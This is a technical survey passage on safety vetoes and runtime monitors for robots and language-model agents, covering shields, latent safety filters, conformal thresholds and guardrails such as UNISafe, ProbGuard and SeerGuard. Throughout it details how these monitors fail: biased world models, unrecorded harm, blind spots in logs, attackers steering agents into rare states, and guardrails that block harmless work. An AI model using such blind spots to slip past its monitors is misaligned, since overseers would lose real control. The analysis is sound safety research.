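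The posterior may not even settle on the nearest false theory. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated data whose true trend was a flat line. About half the points were scattered around the line and the rest lay exactly on it, but all the candidate models assumed equal scatter everywhere. The flat line was among the candidates and was the best of them by several measures. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated models that predicted badly, because of the points that lay exactly on the line. In one example, their method for choosing a learning rate from the data gave a rate of about 0.4, which restored good predictions. They caution that further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur in real-world data.

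Misspecification can also make the stated uncertainty too small. Jewson explains that a Bayesian 95% interval normally comes to match a 95% confidence interval as data accumulate, but not when the model is wrong. Suppose the accident rate is 10% on one day in five and zero on the others, which averages 2%, and the record covers 100 days with 100 drives each. A model that treats all 10,000 drives as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 percentage points either side of its estimate. The estimate varies about three times as much as the model implies, so the interval contains the true average only about half the time.

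Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe a related problem with methods that try to separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. If a method does not account for bias in the model, it overestimates the first and underestimates the second. In the merged road example, the 3.4% risk appears to be pure chance, although looking at the road would change it to 2% or 30%.

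*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves a similar limit for second-order models, which predict a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. If the spread of that distribution is calibrated, it cannot also encode the model's bias. The paper still argues that such models can be trusted locally where they are calibrated. That is reasonable for dry roads, but data from dry roads cannot establish that a model is calibrated on wet ones.

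### Wrong records of harm

Suppose 8% of drives end in a collision, but the car's sensor registers only one collision in four. After 10,000 drives, the record shows about 200 collisions, as it would if the risk were 2%. Every method that counts recorded collisions will allow the drive. If the sensor recorded potholes as collisions, the same methods would block safe drives.

The labels the veto uses to identify harmful states can also be wrong, for example because a sensor failed. Könighofer and colleagues consider it too optimistic to leave sensor faults out of a model and too pessimistic to assume constant failure, so they suggest giving faults a probability. Someone then has to estimate that probability from data that do not depend on the same sensor.

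The α rule can help here, as it did with the disabled sensor, if one of the theories is that the risk is 8% and the sensor misses three out of four collisions. If α is small enough, the veto takes that theory into account and blocks the action. But then no amount of further data from this sensor can clear the action.

### Which premise breaks

The table gives the premise that fails in each case.

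| Cause | Point estimate | Interval or other robust set | PAC guarantee | Cautious theories | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing outcome | The counts cover every outcome | The set gives the outcome some probability | The list of transitions, or the assumed minimum probability, is right | Some theory includes the outcome | Allows if the outcome is harmful |
| Merged states | Each state has one risk per action | The set covers the riskier state | All tries of an action share one distribution | Some theory separates the states | Allows in the riskier state or blocks in the safer one |
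| Changed world | Old frequencies still hold | The set contains the new probabilities | The samples come from the present world | Some theory describes the change | Allows if the danger grew, blocks if it shrank |
| Truth outside the theories | The world is an MDP with these states | The true model is in the set | The true model is of the assumed kind | The true theory has a positive prior | Either |
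| Wrong records or labels | Recorded harm is real harm | The harmful states have the right labels | The program counts real outcomes | Some theory separates recorded harm from real harm | Allows if harm goes unrecorded, blocks after false alarms |

These cases are all consistent with the theorems, which guarantee their conclusions only when their premises hold. For the dry-road data, the PAC guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the accident rate is below 3.4% under the conditions in which the data was collected. That guarantee is still correct when it rains, but it does not bound the accident rate on wet roads.

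The confidence failure rate δ covers only unlucky samples, not this kind of error. If a designer thinks there is a 10% chance that some premise is false, the overall bound on harm is at least 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%, no matter how small δ is or how much more dry-road data the designer collects.

### Making the assumptions checkable

Defenders of these methods can answer that every prediction rests on assumptions, and that in a formal model they are at least written down. An engineer can check a list of transitions for a missing one, and observing a single unlisted event proves the list incomplete. An engineer can also check the accident records by inspecting 100 drives by hand. If the sensor misses collisions on 6% of drives, the inspection has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one missed collision. Jewson describes sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the model slightly and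 sees whether the conclusion changes. Splitting the drives by weather would expose the wet-road error, if the record includes the weather and some wet drives.

A designer can also use a wider set, but a set wide enough to cover large errors blocks far more actions. If the upper end is always at least 2 percentage points above the observed frequency, the set still covers the true risk when it rises from 2% to 4%. Covering the wet road would take a margin of 28 points, and no action could then pass a 5% limit.

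A better approach is to start with a wide set and narrow it only with measurements that bear on the present situation. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this. An expert writes down the system's equations, the unknown quantities and the assumptions about them, then proves, using proof-checking software, that the shield is safe for all values within the stated bounds. The bounds narrow as measurements arrive during operation.

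In their main example, a train must stop before a certain point, but its brakes may not respond exactly as commanded. The actual acceleration is θ × the commanded acceleration + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If *B* is the strongest braking the controller can command, the shield relies only on this much:

guaranteed braking = (lower bound on θ) × *B* − (upper bound on φ)

Suppose *B* is 1 m/s² and the train is travelling at 30 m/s. If θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking is 0.5 m/s² and the train needs 900 metres to stop. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.9 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.05, it needs 529 metres, so the shield can let the train accelerate for longer.

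Another version deals with a track of unknown slope. The expert assumes a maximum slope effect for the whole line and a limit on how much the effect can change per metre. A measurement therefore counts for less the further the train moves from where it was taken. Suppose gravity adds 0.02 m/s² at one point, the effect can change by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre, and the maximum is 0.3 m/s². Ignoring measurement noise, the bound is 0.07 m/s² after 50 metres. After 500 metres the shield uses the maximum, no matter how many measurements were taken around the starting point.

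Feng and colleagues also limit how the agent can use its measurements. Each statistical inference uses part of a total failure budget, typically about one in a million, and the shield skips an inference if too little of the budget remains. The agent may not choose measurements by looking at their values, since it could then keep only the most favourable ones. It also may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

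The version with constant θ and φ can still fail in rain. The shield replaces a bound only with a tighter one, so if the brakes weaken after a good series of measurements, it keeps using the old bound, which is now too optimistic. But the assumption that the brakes' response stays constant is explicit in the specification, so a railway engineer can object to it. The engineer would have much less to check if the specification assumed only that "the true model is in the set."

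Other shields estimate the change itself. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) describe a shield for environments where hidden quantities such as friction or gravity vary. A neural network infers a compact description of the current dynamics from recent transitions. The shield uses this description to predict danger, adds a margin for prediction error and filters out unsafe actions. On the Safe-Gym benchmarks, the method balanced reward and safety better than the methods it was compared with, including under dynamics that were not in its training. Kwon and colleagues also prove a link between the shield's prediction errors and bounds on the average cost rate. The protection therefore depends on how well the network predicts in the new conditions, and a car entering its first rainstorm has few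 transitions in the rain to infer them from.

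## Whether the veto can detect its model's errors while running

When a car whose model assumes a dry road slides on a wet bend, it ends up somewhere the model did not predict. A veto could measure this prediction error and become more cautious before the next bend. It could also check for warning signs before the car moves, such as several models predicting different outcomes. Researchers have tested both methods on robots that use cameras and latent world models.

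### A safety filter inside a latent world model

Roboticists usually call this kind of veto a safety filter. The methods below build on LatentSafe, a filter by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy. In its world model, an encoder infers the internal state from camera images and a dynamics network predicts the next state. Another network learns from labelled examples to give each state a margin, which is negative for failure states.

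The margin describes only the present moment. To look ahead, the filter learns a value function, which estimates the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

value of *s* = the smaller of (the margin of *s*) and (the highest value the robot can reach in the next state)

Suppose a car's current margin is 0.8. Its lowest future margin is 0.3 if it turns and −0.6 if it drives straight into an obstacle, so the value is 0.3. If the car were so close to the obstacle that even its best turn lowered the margin to −0.2, the value would be −0.2, although the car has not hit anything yet.

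Reinforcement learning trains the value function and a backup policy together on futures simulated in the world model. When the agent proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state and computes that state's value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. The value is not a probability, so the threshold does not correspond to a risk limit such as 5%.

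The program learns the value function from simulated futures, so the value function inherits the world model's errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a dangerous area. When the program simulated a drive into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that learns from such futures will treat the drive as safe.

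### Setting a threshold for a warning signal

Conformal prediction uses recorded examples to set the alarm threshold for a warning signal, a number that tends to be high when the model is wrong. With 99 values from normal operation and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the designer sorts the values and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new value from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

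This calculation assumes that the new value and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning any order of them was equally likely. It limits false alarms in normal conditions but does not limit how often the signal stays low when the model is wrong.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does not need exchangeability. The program sets a bound on the next error, checks whether the error exceeds it (a "miss"), and then adjusts a working miss rate:

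new rate = old rate + step size × (target rate − *m*), where *m* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise

The next bound is set so that the share of past errors above it equals the working rate. A lower rate therefore gives a wider bound, and a rate of zero gives an infinite one. Two of the studies below use a target of 20% and a step size of 0.05, so each miss lowers the working rate by 4 percentage points and each success raises it by 1.

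With these settings, the share of misses over *T* steps is always within 17/*T* of the 20% target, even if the world changes. The share is therefore at most 21.7% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 100. For the first 21 steps, the guarantee allows a miss at every step. It also covers only the average, so the misses could all come in the seconds before a crash.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Seo and colleagues designed a filter called UNISafe that treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. After training the world model, they train an ensemble of five or ten smaller networks on the same data. Each starts from different random settings and predicts the next internal state as a probability distribution. Where there is plenty of data, the networks tend to learn the same answer, and where there is little, they tend to differ. UNISafe measures the disagreement as:

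disagreement = (the entropy of the averaged prediction) − (the average entropy of the separate predictions)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the spread comes from chance, so the two terms are equal and the disagreement is zero. The disagreement is large when each network predicts a different narrow range, because the spread then comes from lack of knowledge.

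Seo and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction. They calibrate on whole runs because successive moments within a run are not exchangeable. In one robot task, they calculated the 95th percentile of disagreement across the steps of each of 100 runs, then set the threshold at the 96th smallest of these 100 values. For a new run under the same conditions, there is at least a 95% chance that disagreement will not exceed the threshold on at least 95% of the steps.

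UNISafe gives any transition above the threshold a negative margin while it learns the value function. The backup policy therefore learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations in advance, as it does from known failures. If even the backup action leads to high disagreement, an extended version of the filter stops the robot so a person can help.

The first test of UNISafe used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 safe drives and only 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. UNISafe wrongly rated 5% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 30% for LatentSafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe's backup policy kept the car safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for LatentSafe's. With 1,000 random drives in the data, the two filters were equally accurate, so UNISafe's extra signal helped mainly when there was little data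 on unsafe driving.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results for the standard blocks over 1,000 starting positions and for blocks of varied size, weight and friction.

| Blocks | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Standard | LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
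| Standard | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Varied | None | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| Varied | LatentSafe | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Varied | UNISafe | 64% | 22% | 14% |

With the standard blocks, UNISafe overrode the agent on 38% of steps and LatentSafe on 7%. A version of UNISafe that did not separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge overrode the agent on 51% of steps, left 28% of runs unfinished, and had a failure rate of 18%.

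Seo and colleagues also tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. Because every recording was of a failure, the test could not measure how often UNISafe would block a good move.

They acknowledge that a familiar prediction can still be wrong, and that the ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty because it is a separate set of networks. The conformal guarantee covers the ensemble's false alarms, not the safety of the whole system.

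### When uncertainty estimates track error

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement reveals errors that build up over many simulated steps. They trained world models of a common type on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task, and used them to simulate 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar states. They ran the same actions in the real simulator to measure the models' error.

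Over the 50 steps, the error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but the disagreement between the networks did not. It stayed low from familiar states, and from unfamiliar states it began high but soon fell to the same low level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the simulated futures drifting towards situations that are common in the training data, where the networks agree, even though the real system is in a different state. The evidence for this drift is qualitative and comes from plots of the internal states. The models also predicted rewards that were too high.

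Berger and colleagues list UNISafe among the methods that rely on this kind of uncertainty estimate. In its robot-arm tasks, UNISafe learns from simulations of up to 30 steps, so its value function may miss dangers that appear late in those simulations. Disagreement is more reliable when predicting a single step from a fresh observation. When the models received a new observation at every step, predictions that started from familiar states stayed accurate, and those that started from unfamiliar states improved.

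Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals that need no extra networks:

- how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of its own computation
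- how much predictions vary when only the random seed changes

They divided each signal by the typical amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three. On 9,000 test sequences of 24 frames, each signal's correlation with the model's error had an absolute value of about 0.80. Errors were concentrated where training data were sparse.

They also tested how well the signals identify failures, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94 at detecting predictions that were no better than repeating the last frame. But the amount of motion alone scored 0.93, so the signals added almost nothing there. They were more useful for detecting predictions that ignored the robot's action, where they scored 0.87 to 0.89 and motion scored 0.80.

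The two papers are compatible. Hansen and Wang compared different sequences, and a signal can identify the harder ones even if it falls over the course of each sequence as errors build up. They also used a different type of model and shorter sequences. Their main tests used the same tasks, sensors and physics as the training data, so they measured errors from gaps in the training data's coverage. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results hold for larger models or real robots.

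### Checking the value function one step later

Another approach is to measure the error after the next observation. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) think UNISafe may be too conservative because it can keep a robot out of unfamiliar places that are safe. Their filter, ACoFi, rates the proposed action before the robot moves, then calculates an updated rating from the state the robot reaches. If the first rating was higher, the difference is the error.

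Adaptive conformal inference uses past errors to set an extra margin. If the current bound on the overestimate is 0.5, the filter allows an action only if its rating is about 0.5 above the usual requirement. In the long run, the share of permitted actions that lead to a state with a value below the threshold is at most the target. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee.

In a simulated car task from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each method, the car without a filter spent an average of 287 steps in states with a negative value and reached 5.9 goals. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced this to 140 steps and 1.2 goals. ACoFi, which adapts the threshold, reduced it to 36 steps with a 20% target, also with 1.2 goals. Most of the lost performance therefore came from adding a filter, and at the 20% target the adaptive threshold made the car safer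 without reducing goals further. A 10% target reduced the unsafe steps to 20 and the goals to 0.8.

However, these counts use the learned value function to classify steps as unsafe, so they leave out any danger it misses. ACoFi's error signal has the same problem. It uses a real new observation but rates it with a value function trained on the old model. If a car is moving faster than in the model, the value function may rate its new position as safe because a car at the modeled speed could still turn in time. The two ratings then agree, and the threshold does not change.

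### Widening the set when predictions miss

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare the predicted state directly with the state that the encoder infers from the next observation. Their filter repeats these steps:

1. Measure the distance between the predicted state and the inferred one.
2. Use adaptive conformal inference on the record of these distances to set a radius.
3. Predict the next state if the robot takes the proposed action.
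4. Search all states within the radius of that prediction for the one with the lowest value.
5. Allow the action only if this lowest value is above the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.30. If the value falls by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, a radius of 0.5 gives a worst case of 0.25, and the filter allows the action. With a radius of 2, the worst case is 0.10, and the backup policy takes over. As with an interval MDP, the filter judges the action by the worst case in an uncertainty set, but here the size of the set depends on recent prediction errors instead of the number of past tries.

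The radius has a cap because states far from the prediction may be physically meaningless. Cao and Bansal set the cap using conformal prediction on recorded runs. The radius starts at the cap, and the filter shrinks it if the model's predictions prove accurate.

Their theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for their real robot, there is at least a 75% chance that this happens on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/*T* of steps. The error can exceed the radius without causing harm, since the value may still be high. But the theorem does not limit harm, and a guarantee that allows misses on almost half of all steps is weak even as a bound on prediction error.

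### A slippery car, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi in three settings. In the first, they trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The car hit an obstacle under each of the other three filters. Disagreement within UNISafe's ensemble did not change significantly when the car entered the zone, and UNISafe's score stayed below the threshold until the collision. ACoFi's error signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered. The distance between predicted and inferred states rose sharply, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

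UNISafe did well with a simulated car in its own tests because the training data had a gap and the networks disagreed inside it. In the slippery zone, the positions and steering commands were probably familiar, and every network had learned the same normal speed. Like the wet road, the zone changed what happened next without making the situation look unusual. The slippery zone example shows that this failure can occur, but not how often.

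The second setting was a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, including 1,286 failures. Cao and Bansal then created a mismatch by changing the length of the model's time step or delaying its camera images by up to four steps. Their filter had the fewest failures before they introduced the mismatch. Under the mismatch, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classed the situation as unfamiliar and left the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. It also left more runs unfinished than it had without the mismatch, partly because the agent had not learned how to resume the task after an intervention.

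The better filter here depends on the consequences of stopping. Cao and Bansal argue that a failure is irreversible, while an unfinished run leaves everything intact. By that reasoning, UNISafe's lower failure rate could justify the stalling when a failure would be very harmful and the robot can stop safely.

In the third setting, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, 480 runs in all. In normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed attempts. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few, while UNISafe and the new filter rescued many. UNISafe could respond because the jerk was an unfamiliar action. When the images were ten steps late (about two thirds of a second), the best of the older filters rescued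 half as many attempts as the new one.

These are small samples. If a filter rescues 10 of 20 attempts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its true rescue rate is 27% to 73%. The replays also followed fixed recordings, so the agent could not adapt after an intervention, and UNISafe could not stall as it did in the simulation.

The search for the worst state takes time. Cao and Bansal's filter needed about 40 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. The robot made 15 decisions per second, which allowed about 67 milliseconds for each. A robot that needed 50 decisions per second would have only 20 milliseconds for each, so this filter would be too slow.

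Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say that it has no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem also assumes that the calibration runs resemble the runs in deployment. The filter can break this assumption because its interventions lead to recovery movements that may not appear in the calibration data.

### What a wrong prediction can mean

A large prediction error can come from a bad model or from chance. In the tomato test, the error also rose when the tomato bounced around in the pan, which is hard to predict even with a good model. UNISafe's formula is designed to remove the effect of chance, but the distance between a prediction and an observation includes that effect. A filter based on that distance may therefore become cautious because the environment is noisy, even when its model is good.

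The sensor may also be at fault. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, uses a similar mismatch to question the sensors rather than the model. When a robot has several sensors, the method keeps the combination of readings that best fits the world model's prediction and ignores the rest. In simulated driving tasks with glare, delays and other faults, this preserved performance better than the methods it was compared with, but at least one sensor always worked in these tests.

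That response makes sense if the model is right and a camera has failed. On an icy road, it could make the car discard the readings that show it sliding. Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more cautious in either case, so it does not need to determine whether the model or the observations are wrong. In their tests with late images, the fault was in the observations, and caution still helped.

A small prediction error does not prove safety, because predictions can match observations even when the sensor misses collisions or a dangerous state is assigned a positive safety margin.

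### The first surprise

A veto can measure a prediction error only after the robot has acted. The car in the slippery zone avoided the obstacle because it entered the zone some distance before it, which left time to measure the error and turn. With Cao and Bansal's settings, it takes up to five misses in a row to bring the working miss rate from 20% to zero and the radius to its cap. At 15 steps per second, five steps take a third of a second, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 10 metres. A few large errors may widen the radius sooner.

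Starting the radius at its cap gives some protection against an early surprise, but only for errors about as large as those seen during calibration. A long period of accurate predictions then narrows the set, so if the road turns icy after an hour of normal driving, the veto has a smaller margin than it had in the first second.

If the model's first wrong prediction leads directly to an accident, measuring prediction error comes too late to prevent the accident. Ensemble disagreement can give a warning before the action, but only if the situation differs from the training data in a way the networks can detect. A designer could use disagreement before each action and prediction error after it. Both signals would still fail if a car first met invisible ice at the edge of a cliff, because the networks could not detect the ice beforehand and the prediction error would appear only once the car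 was sliding.

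## Whether the methods carry over to language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a text-generating neural network to choose actions such as clicking a link, running a command or sending a message. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their budget-carrying shield on models with at most 4,950 states. Nobody can list every possible state for an agent that browses, writes code or operates a phone, because every new web page or file could be another state.

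The older methods still work if someone supplies the states. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each state of a known environment to a language model in words and treats the answer as the action. This produces a Markov chain, which is an MDP with the agent's choices fixed, and a model checker can then compute the probability of harm. For open-ended tasks, a designer has to construct a list of states or work without one.

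### Turning an agent's history into a Markov chain

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, construct the list from a few yes-or-no facts. Their system, which they later renamed ProbGuard, works as follows:

1. The designer runs the agent on many tasks and records what happens. Each record is a trace.
2. The program takes the facts it needs, called predicates, from the safety rule. Suppose the agent must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Three predicates give at most eight symbolic states.
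3. The program counts how often each state follows each other state. It gives impossible transitions a probability of zero and adds one imaginary observation to each of the others.
4. The model checker PRISM computes the probability that the agent never reaches the unsafe state, starting from each symbolic state.
5. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up this probability for the current state. If it is below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

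In one example, the unsafe state is a running microwave with a fork inside. The risk of reaching it is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. With a limit of 5%, ProbGuard intervenes before the agent switches the microwave on.

ProbGuard computes this risk assuming that the agent will carry on as it usually does. Most of the earlier vetoes compute it assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible after the proposed action. ProbGuard's chain does not represent actions separately, so it cannot compare two actions proposed in the same state.

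ProbGuard uses a smoothed point estimate, which makes it cautious about states it has rarely seen.

### Household robots and simulated cars

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on an agent that used the language model GPT-4o-mini to do chores in a simulated home. They learned each chain from 30 traces.

| Response | Intervenes if the chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
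|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With the strictest threshold, stopping the agent prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes, but the agent completed only one task in ten. Warning the agent instead prevented 65% of the unsafe outcomes and preserved four fifths of the completed tasks.

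The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation or crash in all seven dangerous scenarios, up to 38.7 seconds ahead. But that longest warning came with a 70% threshold, and the false alarm rate on safe drives at that threshold was 100%. A 30% threshold produced no false alarms, but two of the seven warnings came only 0.34 and 0.01 seconds before the event, and a single check takes about 0.1 seconds.

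### What the PAC statement covers

With enough traces, the learned chain's probability of staying safe is within a margin ε of the true probability, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that estimates from raw frequencies need between 185 and 1,016 traces, depending on the task. Smoothed estimates for the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000. The experiments used 30 because they aimed to test whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the chains.

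Smoothed estimates need far too many traces in the driving tests. The car stays in the same symbolic state on more than 99.9% of steps, so a tiny error in the probability of a rare transition can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose that on each step the car has a 0.01% chance of moving to a state where a crash is certain and a 0.01% chance of moving to permanent safety, which makes the eventual risk 50%. If the program estimates the first chance at 0.02%, its estimate of the eventual risk rises to 67%.

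A margin of 10 points is also too wide for a strict limit, since an estimate that imprecise can never show that a risk is below 5%. Reducing the margin to one point would take 100 times as many traces, or about 18,400 in the easiest case.

The statement applies to the agent that produced the traces, on tasks and surroundings drawn from the same mix. It leaves out two things:

- The predicates may not capture the danger. A rule about forks in microwaves treats a microwave with foil in it as empty, which is another case of merged states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover this.
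- The agent or its tasks may change. ProbGuard does not update the chain while the agent works, so a new language model or a new kind of request can make it out of date. An attacker can also steer the agent into situations that were rare in the traces.

An agent's logs may not contain the information a monitor needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined thousands of recorded runs from agent-security benchmarks and found that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the logs contain as on what rules the designer can express. For example, a monitor can't check a rule against leaking data if the log lists the tools an agent used but not the data it sent.

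### Learning a monitor and a fallback from text

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a guardrail that does not use a list of states. It is a language model with one billion parameters that receives the same text as the agent. Like LatentSafe, it looks ahead with a learned value function, but its safety margin comes from outcomes in a simulator. For a shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. If a proposed action has a negative value, ReGuard replaces it with a safer one.

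One of their shopping runs shows why looking ahead matters. The cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove five items before checkout. An unguarded agent first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The third removal made the cart cheaper, but from then on the lowest total the agent could reach was $50.99. It spent $118.98.

Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard in three simulated domains:

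- **Driving:** ReGuard steered a car past obstacles using only a text description of the scene. It reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A guardrail with access to the true positions succeeded in 85%. The best general-purpose language model they prompted to do the same job, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 40%.
- **Shopping:** ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, as did GPT-4o. With so few carts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate runs from 47% to 99.7%.
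- **Advising a driver:** A second language model played the driver and ReGuard gave it advice. Failures fell from 55% to 25%, or from 68% to 57% when the driver heeded only urgent advice. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering direction, so this tested its ability to persuade.

In the driving domain, they also paired a good fallback with a monitor trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. The success rate barely improved, because the monitor often intervened too late for the fallback to help.

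ReGuard relies on a single value estimate. Pandya and colleagues note that the same text can fit several real situations, and that a robust version would require safety in all of them, but they treat the text as describing only one. The estimate was often too optimistic. ReGuard had rated as safe 44% of the actions from which its own fallback failed to recover. The method also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, and each trained guardrail covers one fixed definition of harm.

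### Predicting the next screen

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) protects agents that operate phones. It first rejects openly malicious requests. Before each tap, an eight-billion-parameter model predicts the next screen as a short text, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. If the label is "unsafe", the task ends. The label comes with no probability, so the veto treats an uncertain prediction the same as a confident one.

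They tested it on 150 high-risk tasks, which the agent should refuse, and 100 low-risk ones. Their paper reports weighted scores, from which one can calculate the approximate completion rates:

| Agent's language model | High-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |
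| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% |

Yu and colleagues describe the loss of usability as minimal, but the two stronger agents lost about a quarter of their harmless work.

SeerGuard's model correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83% for people. In a separate test on recorded phone tasks, half of which were unsafe, it detected 79% of the unsafe tasks, and about a third of its alarms were false.

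*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a related system for computer-using agents that also checks for delayed harm, such as a Python upgrade that fixes one project but breaks the operating system. A language model predicts an action's short-term and long-term consequences and lists the safety policies the action would violate. Fixed rules turn the list into a score, and the agent must reconsider the action if the score is above a threshold. The score is again a single estimate, and it is not a probability.

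### Whether the predictions cause the improvement

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of guardrail with four newer language models. When a prediction could block an action, safety scores on digital office tasks rose for all four agents, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for only one of the four. With the guardrail, the models processed about six times as much text on the office tasks and three times as much on the household tasks.

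They also tested seven language models as predictors on recorded runs. Several detected far fewer risky actions beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy held up. Accuracy can hide this because most actions are harmless.

In another experiment, they altered the predictions to see whether their content mattered. These are the results for one agent on the office tasks:

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Completion score |
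|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted predictions gave the highest safety score because the agent got almost nothing done. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail predicts well. Still, normal predictions improved safety with little loss of completed work, but irrelevant text did not. Trying each action in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) was no safer than predicting its result, because an agent can still do harm at a later step.

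### Abstaining at a calibrated threshold

A predictor can also decline to act when its estimate is too uncertain. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a system named CORA calibrates the boundary between executing an action and abstaining, for agents that operate a screen. Its full title, which *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) cites, refers to conformal risk control. This method chooses the boundary from recorded actions with known outcomes, so that:

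(harmful actions let through + 1) / (recorded actions + 1) ≤ target

With 99 recorded actions and a target of 5%, the boundary may let through at most four harmful ones. The next action then has at most a 5% chance of being both harmful and executed, provided it comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. This limits harm directly, whereas UNISafe's conformal threshold limits false alarms. But as with other limits on single actions, the risk can add up over a long task.

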